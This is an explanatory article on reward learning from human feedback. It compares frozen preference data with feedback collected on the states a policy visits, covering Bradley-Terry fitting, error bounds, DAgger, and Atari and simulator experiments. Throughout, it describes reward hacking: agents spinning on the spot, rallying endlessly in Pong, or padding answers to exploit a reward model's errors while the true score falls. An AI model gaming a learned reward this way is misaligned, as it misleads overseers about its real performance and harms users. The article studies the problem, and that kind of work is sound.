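# Collecting new feedback on the states a policy visits, compared with learning a reward from fixed data

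## What reward learning is, and what "fixed data" leaves fixed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In the textbook version, a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. Reward learning replaces that rule with a statistical model fitted to human data. People demonstrate what they want or say which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. The fitted model can then score any behaviour, including behaviour nobody has looked at, and the agent trains on those scores. When the data are people's judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is best known as a stage in training chat models, although early work applied it to games and simulated robots.

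People can give feedback once, before the agent starts to train, or keep giving it during training. The choice matters because a reward model's errors tend to grow as the agent's behaviour moves away from the behaviour in the data. There are also options in between, because the data consists of recorded behaviour and human labels on that behaviour, and one can grow while the other stays fixed.

### Policy, state and reward in a racing game

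Take an agent that plays a racing game on an Atari console. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the last few frames on the screen. The agent responds with an action, a movement of the joystick, and the game moves to a new state. The rule that links states to actions is the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A full run of the game is a trajectory $\tau$, and a short stretch of one is a segment, or clip. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the return of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can shrink the later ones:

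$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h).$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Every policy has its own state distribution, which is how often it reaches each state. In a driving game, an untrained agent spends most of its time against the crash barrier. After some training, it drives at speed on open road, in parts of the game it never reached before, even though the game and the reward haven't changed.

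A game's score may not measure what people want the agent to do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an Atari agent to drive with the flow of traffic, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of pixels. A person could watch the agent and give it rewards directly, but such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues rule this out as too expensive. Instead, they fit a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ to a much smaller number of human judgements and use it to supply the agent's rewards. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe this approach as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. One advantage is that researchers can swap in a more capable agent and keep the reward model.

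The same vocabulary applies to chat models with a small adjustment. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode usually ends there. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. Most versions also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The prompts typically come from a fixed pool, so "new states" for a chat model means new responses to much the same prompts.

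### Demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations are the older source of human data. If someone drives a car well, for example, inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which that driving would be a good choice. (Imitation learning skips the reward and copies the actions.) But many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits all of them, because it makes every policy equally good. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method needs a person who can perform the task, that it struggles to do better than that person, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. For some tasks, no one can give a demonstration. Christiano and colleagues give the example of controlling robots with many joints and a very non-human shape.

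In a comparison, a rater watches two clips and picks the better one, which requires only that judging a behavior be easier than performing it. Leike and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that it fails in some cases, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer is about as hard as producing it.

Demonstrations and comparisons also differ in which states they cover. A demonstration covers the states the demonstrator reached, so data from a competent driver rarely shows a crash or how to recover from one. Comparisons can cover any recorded clip, good or bad.

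### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison is not yet a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. In the form that Christiano and colleagues use, with $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ for "the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2",

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)}.$$

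If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sums, this simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, which depends only on their difference. If the reward model's scores over the first clip add up to 2 and those over the second to 1, the predicted probability that a rater picks the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=7.39/10.11$, or about 73%. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where only the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted odds of a win. For a chat model, each clip is a single response, and the formula uses the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

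Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ so that these probabilities match what raters picked. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{i\in\mathcal D}\Big(y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip of pair $i$. The rater's answer, $y_i$, is 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second, and one half if the rater called them equal. $\mathcal D$ excludes pairs that the rater could not compare. In the example above, the pair adds $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss if the rater picks the first clip, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if the rater picks the second. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

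Raters sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random, which turns the 73% into 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. The cap reduces the loss from one wrong answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 from about 10 to about 3. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, call Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that may not capture human preference fully. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that the loss measures how well the reward model predicts comparisons, but engineers then use the model to train a policy.

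The loss sums only over pairs of clips that people have labelled. For any other clip, $\hat r$ still returns a number, but no term in the loss depends directly on whether that number is right.

### Two things that can stay fixed

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use notation that makes the separation explicit. They have one dataset of trajectories, with no labels in it, and a second dataset of comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Either can grow without the other, which gives four arrangements. In the racing game they look like this:

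| | No new human labels | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| No new states | Last year's recorded races, with the comparisons that raters made then | Last year's recorded races, with raters comparing more clips from them today |
| New states | The agent keeps driving in the simulator, and a frozen reward model scores it | The agent keeps driving, and raters compare clips of its latest driving |

Both the log of behaviour and the preference labels can be fixed. In *Beyond Reward* (2023), the agent may not act in the environment during training, and it has a static set of trajectories plus stored preferences between some of them. A common language-model example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In its standard form, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026)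 describes it, developers collect the comparisons before training and keep them fixed.

A policy can visit new states while the human data stays fixed. Developers often fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it for as long as they like, as in a single run through Lambert's three steps. The reward model scores all the policy's new behaviour, but those scores are calculated from the old labels, so they add no information about what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning in a simulator also belongs here if the demonstrations stay the same, even when the reward function keeps changing, as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

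In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) collect new labels on old recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. A person compares snippets of the recordings with a goal in mind that they never show in full, such as counter-clockwise laps around the maze. The algorithm picks the pairs on which its current reward estimates disagree most, and the robot does not move again during the questioning.

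Pace and colleagues prove a bound for this arrangement that shows why it is useful to count states and labels separately. The shortfall of the final policy is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the log holds more observed transitions, and the second shrinks as people answer more comparisons, so more labels don't reduce the first. Both terms also include a factor that grows when the log covers the best policy's behaviour poorly, so an old log can be a bad source of states to label, however many comparisons people answer.

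*New labels on the current policy's behaviour.* Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side: the policy plays and trains on the current reward estimate, a person compares pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the language-model version in symbols. With a fixed log, people label responses from the starting policy $\pi_0$, whereas with continuing collection they label responses in round $t$ from $\pi_t$, the policy fitted to the labels of the earlier rounds. The labels come from the same source in both cases, but the fitted reward influences what people see next only when collection continues.

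Those two definitions, like many in the literature, differ in both states and labels. An experiment comparing the two settings can show whether continuing to collect feedback is better or worse, but not whether the new behaviour or the new labels made the difference.

### What "offline" and "online" mean

In robotics and control, "offline" and "online" describe how the states are collected. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from a static dataset of past samples with no further interaction with the environment. Online means that the agent gathers data through its own interaction. Neither term depends on whether a person is still answering queries, so Shin and colleagues call their method fully offline even though a person keeps answering new ones. In a robotics paper, "offline" can therefore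 mean either cell in the top row of the table, while "online" means the bottom row, usually with fresh labels in preference learning.

Language-model papers use "online" in at least two ways, which disagree on whether training against a frozen reward model counts as online. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call an algorithm online if it samples responses from the current policy, which is the bottom-left cell. Their online and offline algorithms start from the same fixed set of comparisons, and they stress that this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where going online normally brings in true rewards. Dong and colleagues use "offline" to mean that the learner cannot query the source of preferences during training, and their "online iterative" RLHF collects new labels on the responses of intermediate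 models. By their definition, training against a frozen reward model is offline, however many responses the policy generates.

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of online and offline learning. It treats the reward model's output as a signal from the environment, which makes ordinary RLHF online and DPO offline. It notes that other researchers reject this because a static reward model cannot keep representing the environment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) is closer to those researchers' view, describing RLHF as online by nature but offline in practice because asking people about every response costs too much.

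A plausible reason for the split is that researchers in each field focus on what is scarce there. Researchers working with robots or in hospitals cannot try things out freely, so they ask whether a method requires anyone to act in the world again. A chat model can produce another thousand responses with some computing time, but people to read them are scarce.

"On-policy" data comes from the current policy, and "off-policy" data comes from some other policy, perhaps an earlier version of the same one. An off-policy learner may still collect new data continually while reusing old data. Most "online" work on language models proceeds in batches, since updating a large model after every comparison would be impractical. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves the word "iterative" for this batched approach. One cycle of collecting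 labels, training the reward model and training the policy is called a round.

New labels do not always come from people. Dong and colleagues define online iterative RLHF with a preference oracle that represents a human rater. They could not afford human feedback, so their training runs use a preference model built from existing public datasets. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) uses the term RLHF for both human and AI feedback. If only human labels count as new, a run in which a fixed model answers every query belongs in the bottom-left cell with the frozen reward model.

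## Why a reward model's errors grow as the policy improves

A reward model's accuracy is an average over some set of behaviour, and training the policy changes that set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the resulting mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses. A short inequality bounds the error and shows when the worst case occurs.

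### The error bound

Let $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ be how often the old policy, whose behaviour people labelled, reaches state $s$, and let $d_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the same for the policy after more training. (For a chat model, $s$ stands for a prompt together with a response.) The reward model's error in a state is $e(s)=|\hat r(s)-r(s)|$, where $r$ is the true reward. Its average error under the new policy is

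$$E_{\text{new}}=\sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\,e(s).$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ changes nothing, provided the old policy sometimes reaches every state that the new one reaches:

$$E_{\text{new}}=\sum_s \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\,d_{\text{old}}(s)\,e(s).$$

Now replace every ratio with the largest one, $W=\max_s d_{\text{new}}(s)/d_{\text{old}}(s)$. The sum can only grow, so

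$$E_{\text{new}}\le W\sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\,e(s)=W\,E_{\text{old}}.$$

The average error under the new policy is at most the average error on the old data multiplied by the largest ratio of the new policy's state distribution to the old data's. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) uses a similar ratio, called the concentrability coefficient, to compare an expert's state-action pairs with those in a fixed dataset.

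If the new policy reaches a state that the old one never did, $W$ is infinite and the bound gives no limit. A chat model gives every possible response some probability, so $W$ stays finite. It can still be very large, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that the model produces one at a time). If training makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times more likely.

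More labels on the old behaviour can lower $E_{\text{old}}$, though perhaps not to zero, but they do not change $W$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly. With unlimited comparisons from the old policy, fitting finds the best approximation for the old policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for the new policy's responses. Training against this reward model may therefore miss the best policy, however many old comparisons are collected. A model flexible enough to match human judgement everywhere would avoid this problem, given enough data in every region, but the rare regions would need a great deal of data.

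### A worked example

Suppose the racing agent can exploit the reward model by spinning on the spot, which the model scores as if it were fast driving. The old policy does this in 0.1% of its clips. The model gives each of these clips a score of 1.5, but the true reward is −1. It scores all other clips correctly. For simplicity, each clip counts as one state.

The error on an exploit clip is 2.5. Under the old policy, the average error is $0.001\times 2.5=0.0025$. After more training, the policy exploits 95% of the time, and the average error is $0.95\times 2.5=2.375$. The exploit has become 950 times more common, and $950\times 0.0025=2.375$. The bound holds with equality here because all of the error comes from the clips whose frequency grew the most.

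If every ordinary clip has a true reward of 0, the reward model's average score for the policy rises from 0.0015 to 1.425 while the true average falls from −0.001 to −0.95. Someone who tracked only the reward model's score would wrongly conclude that the policy had improved greatly.

Testing the faulty model on new comparisons from the old policy would barely reveal the fault. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater shown an ordinary clip and an exploit clip picks the ordinary one 73% of the time. The faulty model predicts that the rater will pick the exploit, so it is right on 27% of these pairs, while a correct model would be right on 73%. But these pairs make up only 0.2% of the old policy's comparisons, so the fault lowers overall accuracy by about 0.09 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from noise with an ordinary test set.

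### Why training finds the overestimated states

The bound describes a worst case. An arbitrary change in the agent's driving policy would usually stay well below it, because most of the extra probability would go to clips that the model scores correctly. Optimisation, however, selects clips by their score, which is the true reward plus an error. Among clips of equal true reward, it therefore favours those the model overestimates most. Underestimated clips become rarer, so their errors count for less in the average, though the policy may miss some good behaviour as a result.

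*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a more ordinary example of these errors than spinning on the spot. If raters tend to prefer longer answers in the training data, the reward model may learn length as a sign of quality. The policy can then write needlessly long answers that score well but help users less.

For a policy trained with a KL penalty, there is a formula for where optimisation ends up. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, start from the standard result that the ideal policy under such a penalty is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

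$$\pi_\beta(x)\propto e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential can turn a mild error in a high-scoring region into a large shift of probability, and Higuchi and colleagues conclude that small prediction error on the starting policy's outputs does not by itself control the value of the trained policy.

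In the racing example, where ordinary clips score 0, the exploit makes up 0.4% of clips under a strong penalty of $\beta=1$. With the same reward model, that share rises to 2% at $\beta=0.5$, 64% at $\beta=0.2$ and 96% at $\beta=0.15$. Weakening the penalty lets a developer get more improvement out of the reward model, but it also makes the policy exploit the model's mistake more often.

The formula describes the end point, and training may stop well before it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the policy changes during training, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, the push towards an output equals its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's current average score. For the racing exploit, this push starts at about 0.0015 and grows about 250 times, to 0.375, by the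 time the exploit makes up half the clips. The policy can therefore look healthy for a long time and then change quickly.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect over a limited training time. They show that some errors help, such as a low score on a mediocre output that would otherwise hold the policy back. So the number of mistakes a reward model makes is a poor measure of the harm they will do. But rarity offers limited protection, because the maximum starting probability their guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with training time. Making an exploit ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount of training time to the guarantee rather than extending it tenfold.

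### Low training error does not ensure low regret

A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best available policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) gives both a positive and a negative result on when a low average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret.

A low enough training error does guarantee low regret if the data distribution gives every state-action pair some probability. A policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for the learned reward can fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$ only if the model overestimates the reward of $\hat\pi$, underestimates that of $\pi^*$, or both. The regret of $\hat\pi$ per step is therefore at most the model's average error under $\hat\pi$ plus its average error under $\pi^*$. If the rarest state-action pair has probability $d_{\min}$ in the data, no policy can visit any pair more than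 $1/d_{\min}$ times as often as it appears in the data, so the regret per step is at most $2E_{\text{old}}/d_{\min}$. In a problem with a million state-action pairs, $d_{\min}$ is at most one in a million, so the guarantee is useful only if the training error is below about a millionth of the range of rewards, and no reward model fitted to human comparisons is assured to be that accurate.

The negative part is that, for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to have an optimal policy with high regret. For example, if the state-action pairs a bad policy visits have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data, a reward model could give those pairs the highest true reward found anywhere and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error would be less than $\epsilon$ times the range of rewards, yet no policy would score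 higher under it than the bad one. In the racing game, such a model can meet an error tolerance of 0.1% of the reward range.

This is a worst-case result. The test on the old data cannot rule out the faulty reward model, but fitting won't necessarily produce it. Whether it does depends on the model and the data, so the experiments that freeze a reward model in games and simulated robotics matter.

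Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the starting policy. The exponential formula makes this plausible. For an exploit with starting probability $p$ to make up half of the policy's outputs, the reward model must score it about $\beta\ln(1/p)$ above everything else. With $\beta=0.15$ and $p$ at one in a million, the required score is about 2.1. If the true reward is −1, the average error on the old data is about three millionths. Rarer exploits need a larger overestimate, but its size grows only with the logarithm of their rarity, while their contribution to the training error falls almost in proportion to their probability. However, as Shang and colleagues point out, a training run of ordinary length may never sample a one-in-a-million output.

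### Which comparisons can correct the error

A comparison gives information only about the difference between two clips' scores, so only a pair with exactly one exploit clip can show that the model has the order wrong. If both clips contain the exploit, the model scores each at 1.5 and each has a true reward of −1. Both sets of values predict a 50–50 choice, so the error cancels. A pair of ordinary clips gives no information about the exploit.

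How often such pairs appear depends on which policy each clip comes from. The table gives the expected number per 100 comparisons when clips are drawn at random from an old policy that exploits 0.1% of the time and a new one that exploits 95% of the time.

| Source of the two clips | Exactly one exploit | Two exploits | No exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the old policy | 0.2 | under 0.001 | 99.8 |
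| Both from the new policy | 9.5 | 90.25 | 0.25 |
| One from each | 94.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

To get ten useful comparisons, raters would have to label about 5,000 pairs of clips from the old policy, about 105 pairs from the new policy, or 11 pairs with one clip from each. Labelling new behaviour helps a great deal, but comparing it only with itself wastes about nine labels in ten, because the new policy behaves so uniformly. Earlier in training, when the policy exploits half the time, half of the pairs within its own data would be useful. Raters therefore need to compare new behaviour with clips from an older policy, a demonstration, or a deliberately varied version of the current policy.

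The theory of learning from comparisons contains the same point. Since Bradley-Terry fixes only differences in reward, an absolute error such as $e(s)$ is not quite the right quantity. If $\Delta(y)$ is the true reward of a response minus its learned reward, *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) measures how well a dataset $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ by comparing it with a baseline policy $\pi'$:

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\Delta(y)-\Delta(y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\mu}\big[(\Delta(y)-\Delta(y'))^2\big]}}.$$

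The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over the reward models under consideration, or zero if that value is negative. The numerator is the average error in the gap between the two policies, and the denominator is the typical error in the gaps that people labelled. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that its version of the coefficient is zero when the baseline has the same distribution as the target policy. If a reward model makes the same error on everything a policy does, that error affects comparisons with other policies but not comparisons within that policy.

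### DAgger: labels where the learner goes

Researchers in imitation learning encountered the problem of shifting states earlier. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a program fits its policy to an expert's recorded actions. One mistake can take the program to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, address this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with expert demonstrations and fits a policy to them. Then it repeats a loop:

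1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert what action to take in each of those states.
3. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones.
4. Fit the next policy to the whole collection.

The expert can also control part of each run, with less control in later rounds, so that an incompetent early policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states. At the end, the user keeps the policy that does best in validation.

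Collecting feedback on the states a policy visits can slow the growth of its errors with the length of the task. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's states, over $T$ steps, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, the extra loss can reach $T^2\epsilon$. This is because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake and may then keep acting badly for up to $T$ more steps. If a policy instead has error $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself, and each of its roughly $T\epsilon$ mistakes adds at most $u$, the extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $u=2$, the two limits are 10 and 0.2. Doubling $T$ raises them to 40 and 0.4.

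The amount $u$ is how much worse a run gets after one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately. It is small if the expert can recover in a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, and then the advantage disappears. DAgger's guarantee also requires a suitable loss function and a policy class that can fit the expert across all the collected states.

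Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track from which the kart can fall. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 data points, with steering supplied by a human expert. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more demonstrations, because the expert's laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The iterative methods encountered these situations during training and learned to get free. In these tests, labels in the states the learner visited helped much more than additional labels in the states the expert visited.

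*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrows the theoretical claim by showing that behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss can also achieve linear growth. The result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains that expert, and the same parameters at every time step. The paper also proves that asking the expert online cannot do better without further assumptions. The quadratic gap is therefore partly a result of the older analysis of cloning, which counted errors step by step.

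The gap returns, and is larger, under other conditions. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert who sometimes takes a random wrong action. Once the noise exceeds roughly one mistake per run, the number of recorded demonstrations needed to learn the clean behaviour can grow exponentially with task length, whereas the growth stays polynomial if the learner can question the expert online. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points to evidence that errors can compound exponentially whatever procedure fits the data. People make mistakes and robots move continuously, so the case for collecting data in the learner's own states still holds, although its strength depends on the task.

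*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to language models that repair software, with a larger model as the expert. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%. The strongest alternative training method scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively. It also trained on states the student visited, so the margin does not measure the value of visiting them. The margin may come more from having the expert take some of the turns, which kept early runs from failing at once.

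### From expert actions to human judgements

Interactive preference learning follows the same loop as DAgger, with a rater in place of the expert. In both, the learner has to make a mistake before anyone can label it. Leike and colleagues describe such feedback in reward modelling as only reactive.

An expert who answers "steer left here" tells the learner how to get back on the track. A rater who only prefers one clip to another doesn't, so the policy has to discover the recovery by trial and error, and the label helps only if the two clips differ in the relevant behavior. A policy trained on preferences can, however, become better at the task than any of its raters.

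The policy and the reward model's errors affect each other. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a trainer says how to improve an action, as in "more to the left", without naming the best one. A model learns to imitate this advice and applies it repeatedly to adjust a robot's actions. Each adjustment moves the action further from those the trainer commented on, so the model becomes less reliable. To address this, Schiavi and colleagues use dataset aggregation, which means collecting new advice on the adjusted actions and retraining the model.

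DAgger's guarantee does not carry over to reward learning, mainly because the policy goes on to optimise the fitted reward. DAgger's learner copies the expert, so low error in the states it visits is enough. A policy trained on a learned reward will leave those states as soon as the reward model scores another region higher. Labels on the current policy's clips can correct the error it is exploiting but miss others, so after a single round of new labels the policy may just exploit a different error. The regret bound also includes the reward model's error on the best policy's behaviour, and if the model underrates that behaviour, the current policy may never produce it for a rater to label. Leike and colleagues therefore want the reward model to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, both to draw it towards good ones and to keep it away from bad ones.

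Reweighting the old comparisons towards the new policy's behaviour can partly replace collecting new labels. In the racing example, though, only about two of 1,000 old comparisons are between the exploit and ordinary driving. If raters wrongly choose the exploit 27% of the time, there is a 7% chance that they chose it in both.

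## Experiments in games and simulated robotics that stop the feedback

The theory leaves open whether ordinary training produces reward-model errors that a policy can find and exploit. Researchers have tested this in simulators by stopping the labels partway through training and letting the policy continue. The policy visits new states whether or not new labels arrive, so these experiments vary only whether new behaviour gets labelled. In most of them, a program replaces the human rater and prefers whichever clip earned more of the game's hidden score. This removes human error and lets the experimenters see when the learned reward diverges from the true one.

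### Labels from the start of training only

In deep reinforcement learning, the claim that feedback has to continue during training goes back largely to an ablation by Christiano and colleagues, which removed one component of their method to see how much it mattered. The full method collects comparisons throughout training. The ablated version, "no online queries", collects them all at the beginning, when the policy has learned little or nothing, and then trains the policy on the resulting reward model. Both versions use about the same number of synthetic labels. The robotics tasks use 700, with five runs of each, and the Atari games use 5,000 to 5,500, with three runs of each.

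Christiano and colleagues report that the ablated version performed poorly. They attribute this to the shift in states, explaining that the reward model captures only part of the true reward and that a policy that maximises that part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, for example, a table-tennis game in which each side tries to knock the ball past the other's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely.

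Suppose the reward model gives −1 for a lost point and, wrongly, 0 for a point won. An agent that wins 21–0 gets a predicted reward of 0, and so does an agent that rallies forever. Once the agent can return every ball, nothing in its training pushes it to score. This error could arise if an untrained player loses most points and wins very few, because the early clips would then show many lost points and hardly any won ones. Later labels would correct it, because a better agent wins a point now and then, and the program prefers the clips in which that happens.

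The number of labels is nearly equal, so the ablation isolates the effect of when they arrive and whose behaviour they describe. But it compares continuing labels with about the least informative fixed dataset possible. People who have to work from fixed data often have recordings of competent play, or of players at several levels, and none of the ablations uses such data. The experiment supports the claim that labels on a beginner's behaviour are a bad guide to an expert's, which is narrower than Christiano and colleagues' conclusion that human feedback in general needs to be intertwined with reinforcement learning.

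### A finished reward model and a new agent

The next experiment starts from much better data. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, first to imitate an expert's demonstrations and then on a reward model fitted to comparisons. Training ran in 500 cycles of 100,000 steps. The reward model stayed fixed during each cycle. At the end of the cycle, the synthetic rater compared some of the agent's latest clips, and the reward model trained on the enlarged collection of comparisons.

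After these runs, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent's task seemed easier because it started with a reward model fitted to all 6,800 labels, while the first agent had started with one fitted to a few hundred.

The second agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in three: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for those three games show the predicted reward rising while the game score falls sharply. The ordinary procedure, helped by some extra labels generated from the demonstrations, reached about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

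The reward models would have looked sound if someone had inspected them beforehand. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of play, and the two agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. But the play came from the first agent after it had finished training, so the plots covered states much like the labeled ones.

Agreement was coarser over 25 steps, which is under two seconds of play, and Ibarz and colleagues connect this to the exploits. If a reward model gets the total right but the timing slightly wrong, an agent can sometimes collect the reward without earning the points. For example, a model that gives the reward just before the character picks up a key would reward an agent for approaching the key repeatedly. Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. Comparing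 a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip produces the same label as comparing it with a 100-point clip, and the model learns the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the two through an intermediate score. In games where points are rare, many pairs contain no points, and the rater labels them equal.

Ibarz and colleagues also saw exploits while labelling continued. The score dropped for a time while the predicted reward rose, particularly when they added errors to the labels. These exploits were temporary because an exploit that works becomes a large part of what the agent does, so it appears in the clips and the rater marks it down. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen feedback.

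The frozen model had been fitted to thousands of online labels, but it lacked labels on the behaviour of the agent now using it. A new agent starts from different random weights, tries things in a different order, and may reach a loophole that the first agent never came near. This suggests that labels gathered during training protect the policy whose behaviour they describe, but may not protect a later one.

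Another possible explanation is that the first agent might have found the same loopholes if it had had more time. It faced each version of its reward model for 100,000 steps before the next version replaced it, while the second agent faced a single version for 50 million steps, 500 times as long. (Successive versions must have resembled each other late in training, so the real difference in pressure is smaller.) Continuing to train the first agent against the frozen model would separate the two explanations. The remedy is more labels in either case, but if time is what matters, even the agent on which the labels were collected is safe only for a while after collection stops.

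Continued labelling didn't fix every problem when people replaced the program as labellers. Ibarz and colleagues' raters labelled new clips roughly every six hours throughout training. In Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The study had only one run of each game at each of two labelling rates, but the problem is general, because new labels will repeat the same preference if raters consistently reward something other than the game's score.

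### More training between labels

In both of these experiments the labels stop. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) kept collecting labels and varied how much the policy trained between batches. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run collected 2,000 synthetic comparisons in 50 batches of 40. The first agent trained for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, depending on the run, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per batch.

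They then froze each reward model and trained fresh agents on it, with the same learning algorithm and new random weights. Each setting had ten runs of reward learning and five fresh agents per run, for a total of 50 fresh agents. This is much more replication than in the Atari test, where the collapse curves show one run per game.

More training between batches made the first agent better and the fresh agents worse. A developer who evaluated only the first agent, as most work on reward learning had done, would therefore pick the setting that produced the worst reward model for training fresh agents.

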